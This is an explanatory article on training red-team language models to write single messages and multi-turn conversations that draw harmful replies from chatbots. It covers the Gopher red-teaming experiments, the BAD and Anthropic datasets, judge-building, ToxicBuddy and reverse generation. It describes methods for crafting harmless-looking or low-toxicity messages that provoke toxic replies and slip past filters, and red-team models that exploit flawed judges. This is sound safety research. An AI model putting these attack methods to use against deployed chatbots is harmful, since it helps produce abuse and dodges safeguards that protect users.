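# Training red-team language models to write harmful prompts in conversation

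## What is a red-team language model, and why does conversation matter?

Red teaming means attacking a system before anyone hostile does, so that its makers can find and fix its failures. For chatbots, this began as manual work, with people typing messages and noting which ones drew a harmful answer. A red-team language model automates this work. Researchers prompt or train it to write inputs that make another model fail. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "autousers" and "investigator agents" as alternative names, and other papers use "attacker".

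The red-team model attacks a target model, which is the chatbot or other system under test. A judge checks whether the target's output is harmful. The judge can be a classifier, another language model or, for simple failures, a few lines of code. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out a loop in which the red-team model writes a message, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. The researchers then keep the messages that drew harmful replies.

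Suppose a shop wants to know whether customers can talk its support bot into promising refunds that the shop does not offer. A red-team model writes fifty thousand customer messages overnight, the bot answers them, and the judge marks every answer that contains such a promise. If it marks 200, the shop has 200 concrete failures to look into. The usefulness of this process depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because the shop has to sort through any false alarms and won't know to fix the kinds of promise that the judge misses.

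### How training changes what the model writes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Given only an instruction in its prompt, the model will already write believable customer messages, though perhaps only a few will get a refund from the bot. Training makes the model more likely to write messages that get a refund.

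Fine-tuning on examples is the simpler way. Researchers collect messages that worked and continue training the model on them, which makes those messages and similar ones more probable. The model learns to imitate past successes, but the procedure doesn't check whether a newly written message succeeds.

Reinforcement learning trains the red-team model on whether its messages work. The model writes a message $x$, the target answers with $y$, and the judge's score $r(x,y)$ serves as the reward. Over many rounds, training raises the probability of messages that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. Because the reward covers only success, the model can do very well by repeating one odd sentence that works every time. It can also drift towards garbled strings if the judge wrongly gives them high scores.

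The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, $p_0$, and subtract from the reward a measure of how far the trained model, $p_r$, has departed from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence "KL penalty". In its common form the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_r \,\|\, p_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_r \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

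The divergence is zero when the two models give every message the same probability. It grows when the trained model concentrates on messages that the starting model would rarely have written. For example, a message that has become a hundred times more probable contributes $\log 100$, about 4.6, each time it comes up. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. A high value keeps the messages varied and ordinary but makes them somewhat less successful, and a low value does the reverse. Huang and colleagues leave the penalty out of their own training.

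### From single messages to conversations

So far each attack has been one message. In a conversation the red-team model has to write the user's side turn by turn, and what it should write next depends on what the target has just answered. Let $x_i$ be the user's $i$-th message and $y_i$ the target's reply to it. The red-team model draws its next message from

$$p_r(x_i \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}),$$

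and the target draws its reply from $p_t(y_i \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_i)$. The bar reads "given": each side writes in the light of everything before it. At $i = 1$ there is no history, and the formula shrinks back to the single-message case. The judge changes too. Huang and colleagues define it as a rubric that takes all the messages and replies together and returns 1 if the conversation shows the behaviour sought, 0 if not.

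Recent systems train the red-team model to write each message based on the conversation so far. In *RedCoder* (2025), which concerns models that write code, each training example pairs the conversation up to a given point with the next user message.

A further difficulty for reinforcement learning is that an early message may help an attack without drawing a harmful reply itself. A customer who wants an improper refund might first ask how long the shop has been in business, get a friendly and harmless answer, and only then press for the refund. A method that scores each message by the immediate reply gives the opening question no credit, however much it helped. *There are Levels to It* (2025) criticizes this approach and treats the whole dialogue as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next.

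### What context does to a message

The message "Could you make it sound more official?" is harmless on its own or after a draft notice about bin collection. But if the user has spent the previous two turns asking for a doctor's note, signed by a made-up doctor, to get out of a day's work, a chatbot that obliges is helping with a small forgery. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot distinguish the two cases, because the words are identical.

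Some failures can occur only in a conversation. For example, Huang and colleagues test whether a chatbot that has given a correct answer will say it was mistaken when the user challenges it. That reply is an error only because of the earlier turn, since it would be appropriate if the first answer had been wrong.

A reply can also offend simply by agreeing. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, studied this with ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads. They had two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, add a reply to each thread. Five crowdworkers per thread labelled every comment as offensive or safe and marked whether it agreed with the comments before it. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The gap was wider among the human Reddit users, who agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues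 suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment usually don't reply to it, so the replies the models trained on lean towards approval.

The labels were noisy, particularly those for agreement in the chatbots' replies, so I would treat the exact ratio with some caution. I think a later comparison in the same paper makes the point more clearly than the headline number, though it is also small. Two annotators judged four systems' replies to 250 offensive threads. BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot fine-tuned on polite conversation, gave the fewest offensive replies (13.6%) but agreed with the offensive comment most often (26%). Its politeness training had made its wording less offensive without stopping it from agreeing with offensive comments.

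All these models are long obsolete, and these results don't give a failure rate for a current assistant. But newer models still have the weakness in conversation. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes a red-team model that plans over several turns and outperformed single-turn methods across 12 target models.

### The conversations that people wrote

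Researchers paid people to write adversarial conversations before models could write them. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into unsafe replies. These conversations became the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset. Each had 14 messages, counting both sides, and the human spoke first. The worker marked each reply "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it was unsafe, guessed how much of the population would object: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other people then verified the labels.

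The BAD dataset contains 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. The bot wrote at least one offensive message in 4,581 of the dialogues. These totals combine many bots, including some with safety filters and one that the researchers had steered towards hostility, so they are not a failure rate for any single system.

Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers caught easily. When new instructions suggested open questions on sensitive topics instead, the bots failed more often, even though the workers' own messages became cleaner. Over the whole dataset, bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of safe ones. A filter on user messages would not prevent the offensive replies to safe messages. Workers also did better later in a conversation. Xu and colleagues report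 a regression in which each further message raised the odds of an unacceptable reply by about 15%. They attribute this to workers learning the particular bot's weak spots, but accumulated unpleasant context might produce the same pattern, and the regression does not separate the two explanations.

On this data, seeing the conversation history helped classifiers only a little. Xu and colleagues scored classifiers by F1, which combines how many unsafe messages a classifier catches with how often the messages it flags are unsafe (100 is perfect). Classifiers trained only on older data reached at most 61.5 on BAD. One trained on BAD with the conversation attached reached 80.8, but one trained on BAD's single messages alone still reached 78.3. Most of the gain came from the examples being adversarial. This fits ToxiChat, where most offensive replies were offensive even without context. But Sun,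 Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built a dataset rich in cases that do depend on context, and existing safety tools failed badly on it.

The AI company Anthropic collected a larger dataset two years after BAD. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to misbehave. Each worker first briefly described their plan, then held an open-ended conversation on a single topic. Anthropic asked for four turns, each a message and its reply, and most conversations had one to four. At every turn the assistant gave two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced pairs of better and worse replies.

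Ganguli and colleagues measured harm in two ways. The worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Separately, a model trained on the pairs scored each reply for harmlessness, given everything before it, and the lowest score served as the score for the whole conversation. Workers counted about 35% of their attempts as successes. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49. An automatic judge therefore has to answer a question on which careful people disagree fairly often.

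The attacks were also less varied than one would expect from their number. Around 50 workers wrote about 80% of them, and some workers filled in templates, changing one word at a time, because they were paid by the batch.

### Plenty of harmful text, few adversarial conversations

Ganguli and colleagues call manual red teaming at scale expensive and possibly slow. Most of their team came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earned \$7.50 to \$9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, wages for the whole set of conversations would come to roughly \$58,000 to \$74,000, which a large laboratory could afford. This estimate leaves out recruitment, review, and the care needed by people whose job is to read abuse.

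The larger burden is repeating the work, because conversations aimed at one generation of models become less effective against the next. Huang and colleagues found that models released within a year of a fixed set of conversational tests from February 2024 made almost no errors on it. A red-team model that learned from the newer models' replies could still find failures in them. BAD is still used despite its age, and *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists it among the development data for that year's competition.

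Harmful text is much easier to find as single messages than as part of a conversation. Xu and colleagues could draw on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, all single messages. Baheti and colleagues report that most research on detecting toxic language had studied posts without the messages that came before them. A red-team model trained on such material can learn what harmful messages look like, but not how a conversation leads to one, which it must learn in order to write $x_i$ from the history.

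The central problem is therefore to turn plentiful standalone text into scarce dialogue without paying someone to write every conversation. One approach is context synthesis, in which a model invents a plausible conversation where a given text would occur, and a check discards incoherent results. For instance, a forum comment that elderly drivers are all idiots needs some earlier talk of traffic to make it a believable next message, and a chatbot that has the chance to agree. If the standalone text is a harmful reply, a model can instead learn to write the message that would have come before it. This is the "reverse generation" method of *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (2022).

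## How were the first red-team models trained?

In February 2022, DeepMind published a test in which Perez and colleagues used one language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot. Both the question writer and the chatbot were copies of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A hand-written prompt made the chatbot act as a polite assistant.

The targets in this section are chatbots and text generators from 2023 or earlier, and Gopher's assistant relied only on a prompt to keep its replies polite. Later in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew. The failure rates below are therefore a poor guide to current assistants. The training methods and their problems are more relevant today than those rates.

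### From a one-line prompt to reinforcement learning

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of writing questions, each building on the results of an earlier one. To judge the replies in all four, they fine-tuned a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, on the BAD conversations. This model gave each reply a probability $r$ of being offensive, and they counted a reply as offensive if $r$ was 0.5 or above.

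The first method, zero-shot generation, used no examples and no training. The researchers gave Gopher the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it write the first item. They cut each text after its first question mark, discarded duplicates and anything without a question mark, and continued until they had 500,000 questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

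Next came few-shot generation, in which the prompt also contains examples to imitate. Before each new question, the researchers drew five zero-shot questions at random and added them to the list. They weighted the draw by the judge's score, so that a question had a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,r/T}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

With this weighting, a question whose reply scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. Gopher's prompts therefore mostly contained questions that had drawn offensive replies, and it wrote more like them. Drawing a fresh set of five questions for each prompt kept the prompts varied. The share of offensive replies roughly doubled, to 7.7%, without any change to the model itself.

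The third method was to fine-tune Gopher on the zero-shot failures. The researchers trained on 90% of them and held back the rest to check progress. They trained for only one pass through the data, because more passes would have pushed the model towards repeating the same questions. This raised the share slightly further, to 8.7%.

Reinforcement learning started from that fine-tuned model. The reward for a question was $-\log(1-r)$, which rises more and more steeply as $r$, the judge's probability of offence, approaches 1. It's about 0.7 at $r = 0.5$, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, so the reward was much higher for a near-certain offence than for a probable one. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3. The algorithm, advantage actor-critic, also trains the model to predict the reward as it writes. It then makes each question more or less probable depending on whether the actual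 reward was above or below the prediction.

Perez and colleagues combined this with a KL penalty, measured from the fine-tuned model:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \, L_{\text{KL}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{reward}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty, and $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the actor-critic loss, which falls as the questions receive higher rewards. The balance between the two terms depends only on the ratio of their weights, so $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is roughly equivalent to $\beta$ in the usual formula. The researchers tried $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, or a $\beta$ of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43.

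### Harder questions, fewer kinds of failure

Perez and colleagues measured the questions' difficulty, which is the share that draw an offensive reply, and their diversity. For diversity they used Self-BLEU, which is based on each question's closest match in wording among 1,000 others from the same method. A high Self-BLEU means that the questions resemble one another. They also tested the 2,598 opening questions that people had written for BAD.

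| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

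The questions get harder and more alike with each of the first six rows. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate, but 78% of the questions at 0.3 contained the same word. The model kept asking versions of one hypothetical question that the chatbot handled badly. This mode collapse happened despite the KL penalty.

At a 42.3% success rate, half a million questions would produce over 200,000 failures, but a developer who fixed the response to that one hypothetical might remove most of them. The 18,444 zero-shot failures were far more varied. Perez and colleagues sorted them into 100 groups by wording and found several weaknesses. For instance, the chatbot went along with questions that assumed something unethical and gave crude answers when asked about embarrassing moments. They traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times. The 42.3% figure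 is more useful as an estimate of how the chatbot would fare against someone who had found a weakness and kept exploiting it.

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the trained model's questions were about as difficult and varied as the human ones, but not better on both measures. By the judge's count, about five in six of the zero-shot failures followed an inoffensive question, compared with roughly a quarter of the failures from human questions. People tended to provoke the chatbot by being offensive. Of the 100 noun phrases most associated with the chatbot's offensive replies, 37 never appeared in BAD.

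In an appendix, Perez and colleagues repeated the zero-shot and few-shot methods with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the red-team model. With $T$ lowered to 0.01, so that the prompt favoured the most successful examples even more strongly, its questions drew offensive replies 11.4% of the time at a Self-BLEU of 32.8. That nearly matches the human success rate with much more variety, and it required no training. However, 24.2% of the questions were themselves offensive, so a filter on user messages would catch more of these attacks.

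Prompting also made it easy to look for leaks of personal information. The researchers changed the list's heading to ask for questions about a person's phone number and generated 100,000 of them. A rule that matched the format of a phone number found numbers in 3,206 replies, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. Among the replies to the original half million questions, another rule found 1,709 that copied 13 consecutive words from the training data. When the researchers asked for home addresses instead, only one reply matched, and the address looked made up. They concluded that the risk of leaking home addresses was low, though this applies only to the kinds of question they tried.

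### How good does the judge have to be?

A trained classifier judged whether text was offensive. When Perez and colleagues used it to check the red-team model's questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as chatbot replies. They traced this to the classifier's training data, BAD, in which humans wrote every odd-numbered message. Those messages were more often offensive, so the classifier had learned to associate odd-numbered positions with offensive language. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, making the question the second message, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

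In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) asked Irving, who supervised the project, whether the approach depended on a good judge. Irving said it didn't. The judge mainly has to avoid missing failures, because developers can make it more sensitive and then have people review what it flags. It is good enough if it cuts a million replies down to a few thousand that include most of the bad ones. Irving added that later work used those human reviews to retrain the classifiers and then repeated the process.

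This argument works well for zero-shot questions, which Gopher wrote without reference to the judge. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which can steer the model towards the judge's mistakes. If that happens, the share of false alarms rises as training goes on, and human reviewers may end up with almost only false alarms to review.

### Letting the conversation run

Each of the half million questions was only the first turn of a conversation. To look for failures that take longer to develop, Perez and colleagues had the red-team model and the chatbot talk for up to 16 turns, eight each. About a quarter of these conversations ended early because the red-team model produced an end-of-dialogue signal.

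They set up the red-team side in four ways and sampled 4,000 conversations from each:

- In the zero-shot version, the prompt described a user who was subtly trying to provoke the chatbot while staying fairly polite.
- The conditional zero-shot version used the same prompt, but the first message came from the earlier set of zero-shot questions.
- For the few-shot version, the prompt also included two example conversations, drawn at random from 85 BAD dialogues in which the bot had replied offensively at least seven times.
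- The non-adversarial version used the chatbot's own polite prompt to write both sides, which gave a baseline for conversations in which nobody was trying to cause trouble.

None of these methods trained a model to hold conversations. The red-team model trained with reinforcement learning wrote only opening questions, and the one that held conversations was only prompted to do so.

With all three adversarial methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. Some conversations began harmlessly and became offensive only later, so a test of just the opening messages would have missed the problem. In one published example, the judge labeled most of the chatbot's replies offensive but none of the red-team model's messages.

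Perez and colleagues also measured how likely a reply was to be offensive when every earlier reply had been. Under all the methods, this likelihood rose with the number of earlier offensive replies. They concluded that "offensive replies beget offensive replies" and recommended stopping such conversations as early as possible.

The measurement doesn't establish the causal part of that conclusion. Suppose half of all conversations are about gardening and never produce an offensive reply. The other half are about a family quarrel, and each reply in them has a 50% chance of being offensive, regardless of what came before. The first reply is then offensive in 25% of all conversations. But after one offensive reply, the topic must be the quarrel, so the next reply has a 50% chance of being offensive. The chance has doubled even though no reply influenced another. A better test would be to replace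 an offensive reply with a polite one, continue the conversation, and check whether the later replies improve.

The steady rise over the turns is stronger evidence that context matters, because it doesn't depend on selecting conversations that had already gone wrong. The practical advice applies under either explanation, because even if an offensive reply doesn't cause the next one, it's a sign that the conversation is the kind that produces them.

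### Building the judge from the target's own text

Perez and colleagues started with a judge and looked for failures. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, objected that a developer who already has a reliable judge could use it to filter the model's output. Red teaming is more valuable when nobody can yet say precisely what a failure looks like, so they proposed building the judge during red teaming.

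Their method has three steps. The red team first samples a large amount of text from the target, groups it by the target's internal activations, and takes an equal number of sentences from each group so that rare kinds of output are well represented. People then label these sentences, and the team trains an ensemble of five classifiers on the labels. Finally, a small language model, GPT-2-large, learns by reinforcement learning to write prompts whose continuations the classifiers mark as harmful. The model also earns a higher reward when the prompts in a batch differ from one another.

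Casper and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2-xl, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. The classifier marked under 1% of the model's ordinary output as toxic, but an average of 31% of its continuations of the adversarial prompts. This classifier was separate from the five that supplied the reward, so the red-team model had learned more than how to exploit flaws in the classifiers that rewarded it. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, the prompts were little more than two words repeated, and none of the continuations was toxic.

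The second, more ambitious experiment tried to make text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, state something obviously false. Two contractors labelled each of 20,000 statements from the model according to common knowledge. The team had planned to use only "true" and "false", but after reading the output they added "neither" for opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. About 60% of the statements were labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two contractors gave the same label 60.5% of the time.

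The classifiers trained on these labels marked 30% of the original statements as false, and 74% of the text that followed the adversarial prompts. This increase may overstate the attack's success, because the same classifiers had also supplied the reward, and they had recognised only 44% of the false statements in held-out examples. The prompts had drifted towards American party politics, which the labelled data hardly covered. Casper and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers had generalised to political misinformation. However, many of the continuations printed in the paper are garbled fragments, and it's hard to say whether some of them contain any claim.

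The comparisons with other judges are more convincing. When the team trained the classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims, the share of output marked false rose from 61% to 95%, but the text was mostly abusive or violent and made no claims that could be true or false. With labels from ChatGPT, which agreed with the human labels on 54% of the statements, the share rose from 17% to 76%, and the output was abuse or nonsense resembling computer code.

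The score was 74% with the human-labelled judge and 76% with the ChatGPT-labelled one, so the worse run scored slightly higher. The researchers found the difference by reading the output. They think the existing data and the ChatGPT labels gave the red-team model a reward that was easier to exploit. The results fit that explanation, but they come from a small number of runs and the researchers' own reading of samples.

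### Harmless-looking questions that draw toxic replies

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) wanted a red-team model whose own messages would pass a toxicity filter. Their system, ToxicBuddy, is a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, far smaller than Gopher, which they trained by fine-tuning alone.

The training data came from a large trial run. Si and colleagues took a million comments from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and sent them one at a time to two public chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a bot trained on Twitter data. They scored the comments and replies with Perspective, Google's toxicity tool. Of all exchanges with BlenderBot, 5.21% paired a harmless comment with a toxic reply, compared with 2.68% for the Twitter bot. Both sides were toxic in 3.17% of the BlenderBot exchanges. This share was smaller mainly because there were fewer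 toxic comments than harmless ones. About 11% of toxic comments drew toxic replies, compared with 7% of harmless comments.

For each chatbot, Si and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model on the harmless comments that had drawn toxic replies from that chatbot, then used it to generate 3,000 new messages. Against the Twitter bot, 23.47% of exchanges paired a harmless message with a toxic reply, almost nine times the rate for the original comments. Against BlenderBot, the rate was 2.70%, about half the rate for the original comments. Si and colleagues suggest that BlenderBot was so sensitive to exact wording that small changes made the attack fail.

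The messages modelled on the Twitter bot's failures also drew toxic replies from chatbots not used in the training. The success rates were 3.27% for a medium-sized BlenderBot, 6.67% for a large one and 8.27% for DialoGPT. Training only on the groups of comments that had drawn the most toxic replies raised the rate for the large BlenderBot to 10.57%. It raised the rate for the Twitter bot to 37.67% but made the messages more alike, the same trade-off that Perez and colleagues had found with Gopher.

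These rates depend on Perspective, which Si and colleagues checked against their own reading of 950 sentences. Only 53% of the sentences it flagged were toxic by their majority vote, and it missed 36% of the toxic sentences. A second classifier gave similar results for the two BlenderBots but flagged only 3.70% of DialoGPT's replies, less than half of Perspective's figure. The ranking of the chatbots is therefore less certain than such precise rates suggest.

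Si and colleagues also tested several defences. A safety filter cut the success rate on the large BlenderBot from 6.67% to 0.80%, but it also blocked proper answers to harmless messages. Fine-tuning the chatbot on conversations that recover from a bad reply lowered the rate to 2.77%, with less damage to ordinary use.

ToxicBuddy also beat messages from BAD, which people had written to provoke chatbots. Those messages succeeded 3.50% of the time on the large BlenderBot and 1.69% on DialoGPT. But the scoring counted only harmless messages that drew toxic replies, so toxic human messages could not count as successes. Si and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, so the chatbots received the BAD messages without the conversations they were written in.

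## How can a model write the message that led to a harmful reply?

In reverse generation, a model receives a reply and writes a message that could have come just before it. If the reply is "Just tell your boss you're ill", the message might be "I don't feel like going to work tomorrow." Researchers can therefore start from a harmful reply or comment that has no surrounding conversation. ToxicBuddy and the Gopher models instead wrote a message first, and the researchers found out afterwards what reply it drew.

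*Say What I Want* (2019) describes an early version, a "Reverse Dialogue Generator" trained by reinforcement learning to find an input that made a chatbot return one chosen reply. In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also started from a particular reply, but wanted messages that often draw unsafe replies of any kind. They call the message before a reply its "context", which in their data is always a single message.

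### Scoring a message by the replies it draws

A chatbot that picks its words at random may answer the same message safely one time and unsafely the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each message by its induction success rate, the share of a chatbot's replies to it that are unsafe. For a message $c$ and a set $R$ of sampled replies, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \text{unsafe}(c, r),$$

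where $\text{unsafe}(c,r)$ is 1 if the reply is unsafe after that message and 0 if not. They sampled ten replies per message, and the chatbot drew each token from its ten most probable candidates. Seven unsafe replies out of ten give a rate of 0.7.

Two classifiers labeled replies as safe or unsafe. Perspective took only the reply as input, while the classifier that Xu and colleagues had trained on BAD took both the message and the reply, so it could detect a reply that was harmful only as an answer to that message. A reply counted as safe only if both classifiers labeled it safe. This rule misses fewer harmful replies than either classifier would alone, but it also includes the false positives of both.

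Ten replies give only a rough estimate of how often a message draws unsafe replies. If the true rate is 40%, at least five of the ten will still be unsafe about 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each message on three chatbots (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Baidu's Plato2) and keeping only those that drew unsafe replies at least 50% of the time on all three. If the true rate were 40% on each chatbot, a message would pass all three tests by luck only about 5% of the time.

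They first applied the score to messages written by people. They took each human message and the bot's reply from the BAD conversations, then removed repeated messages, which left 38,472 pairs. They left the rest of the conversation out of each pair because many turns in BAD had little to do with what came before.

Each message also received a toxicity score from Perspective and one of twelve categories. Six of the categories, including insult, threat and profanity, came from Perspective. If a message scored below 0.5 on all six, a separate classifier assigned it a topic, such as drugs, politics, religion or medicine, or labeled it "none".

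More toxic messages generally drew unsafe replies more often. Part of this link could come from how the replies were judged, because the BAD classifier also sees the message and may be more likely to label a bland reply unsafe when the message is toxic. But toxicity did not fully explain which messages worked. Insults were more toxic than threats on average, yet they had a lower induction success rate on all three chatbots. Sexually explicit messages worked much better than threats on BlenderBot and Plato2, and about as well as threats on DialoGPT. A red team that tested only its most toxic messages would miss some of the most effective ones.

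### Swapping the message and the reply

Of the 38,472 human messages, 14,302 (37%) reached an induction success rate of 50% on all three chatbots. These became the seed set. Zhang and colleagues used 80% of them to fine-tune a copy of DialoGPT and set aside the rest for validation and testing.

The model needs no new machinery. An ordinary chatbot learns to predict the reply from the message, and here the researchers swap the two. Let the reply be $r$ and let the message $c$ consist of the tokens $c_1, \ldots, c_N$. Training minimises

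$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(c_t \mid r, c_{<t}),$$

where $c_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the message before position $t$. The model still writes the message from its first word to its last, but it has already read the reply. The loss covers only the tokens of the message, so the model learns nothing about writing replies.

If a model gives the three tokens of a message probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and the loss is the average, 1.53. Raising $e$ to that power gives a perplexity of about 4.6, so the model's average uncertainty at each token was equivalent to a choice among about 4.6 equally likely tokens. Training raises the probability of the real message, which lowers the loss.

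This loss does not reward the model for drawing an unsafe reply. The model learns what effective messages look like because the seed set contains only effective messages, and it learns from the reply what the message should be about.

To make new messages, Zhang and colleagues returned to the 14,302 seeds. For each seed, they randomly picked one of each chatbot's ten sampled replies, which gave 42,906 replies across the three chatbots. The reverse model wrote one message for each reply using nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest group of candidates that together hold 90% of the probability and so leaves out very unlikely ones.

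They then tested the new messages the same way as the old ones. Each message got ten replies from each of three chatbots, so there were almost 1.3 million replies to judge. Of the generated messages, 22,069 (51%) passed, compared with 37% of the human messages from BAD. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it had learned only from human messages that had already passed.

The starting replies were also less harmful than the method's description suggests, because the researchers chose at random among the ten replies and sometimes picked a safe one. The seeds' average induction success rates were between 0.75 and 0.79, so roughly a quarter of the starting replies must have been classified as safe. Some of the reverse model's success must therefore come from imitating provocative messages, as the fine-tuned Gopher had done, rather than from working back from harmful text.

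### Asking for a category

After this round the researchers had 36,371 messages, but only 0.4%, or about 145, were medical. Bad medical advice from a chatbot may matter more than bad language, and 145 messages is a small sample for learning when a chatbot gives such advice.

When the reverse model started from all kinds of reply, 0.3% of its messages were medical. Starting only from replies to medical messages raised the share to 5%. Zhang and colleagues then added the name of the category to the end of each reply during training, so that the model learned to associate the label with the kind of message that followed. With the label for medicine, the share rose to 19%.

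Four out of five messages still missed the category. The label only makes the category more likely, so a classifier has to sort the output. A message that misses can still be used if it passes the induction test. For example, a message about politics can go into the dataset under politics.

The researchers used this method for every category with fewer than 3,000 messages to bring each above that number. The resulting dataset, BAD+, contains 122,692 messages, including the 14,302 written by humans.

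| | Seed messages from BAD | BAD+ |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 14,302 | 122,692 |
| Average toxicity | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Induction success rate, BlenderBot | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Induction success rate, DialoGPT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Induction success rate, Plato2 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The high success rates partly reflect the selection rule, which excluded messages with a measured rate below 50% from both sets. Some messages will also have passed by luck, so the averages would probably be slightly lower on fresh replies. The more informative result is that the dataset grew more than eightfold without becoming more repetitive. Self-BLEU, which measures repetition, did not change. The proportion of four-word sequences that are distinct fell from 0.86 to 0.71, but it tends to fall as any collection grows because common phrases recur. It returned to 0.86 when Zhang and colleagues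 drew random samples of 14,302 messages from BAD+.

The messages did become more toxic, however, so a filter on user messages would catch more of BAD+ than of the human seeds.

### Lowering toxicity while raising success

To get milder messages that still work, Zhang and colleagues left the reverse model as it was and changed how they drew words from it. They combined the probabilities of three models:

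- $P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)$ comes from the ordinary reverse model.
- $P_\gamma(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)$ comes from a second reverse model, which they trained to write toxic messages.
- $P_\varphi(c_t \mid c_{<t})$ comes from a plain language model of messages that does not see the reply.

At each step, the next token is drawn with a probability proportional to

$$P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}{P_\gamma(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}{P_\varphi(c_t \mid c_{<t})}\right)^{\beta}.$$

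The researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by hand. If both are 0, only the ordinary reverse model remains. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the weights of the KL penalty, which is applied during training.

The factor with $\alpha$ lowers toxicity. Suppose the message so far is "My boss is a". The ordinary reverse model gives "fool" and "perfectionist" a probability of 0.1 each, while the toxic model gives them 0.2 and 0.05. The ratios of ordinary to toxic probability are 0.5 and 2. Setting $\alpha = 2$ squares these to 0.25 and 4, which makes "perfectionist" sixteen times as likely as "fool".

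The factor with $\beta$ is there to raise the induction success rate, and the reasoning behind it uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(c)}.$$

The attacker wants $P(r \mid c)$, the chance that the message draws this reply, to be high. The reply is fixed while the model writes, so $P(r)$ is a constant and $P(r \mid c)$ rises and falls with $P(c \mid r)/P(c)$. The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which gives

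$$\frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)} = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}{P_\varphi(c_t \mid c_{<t})}.$$

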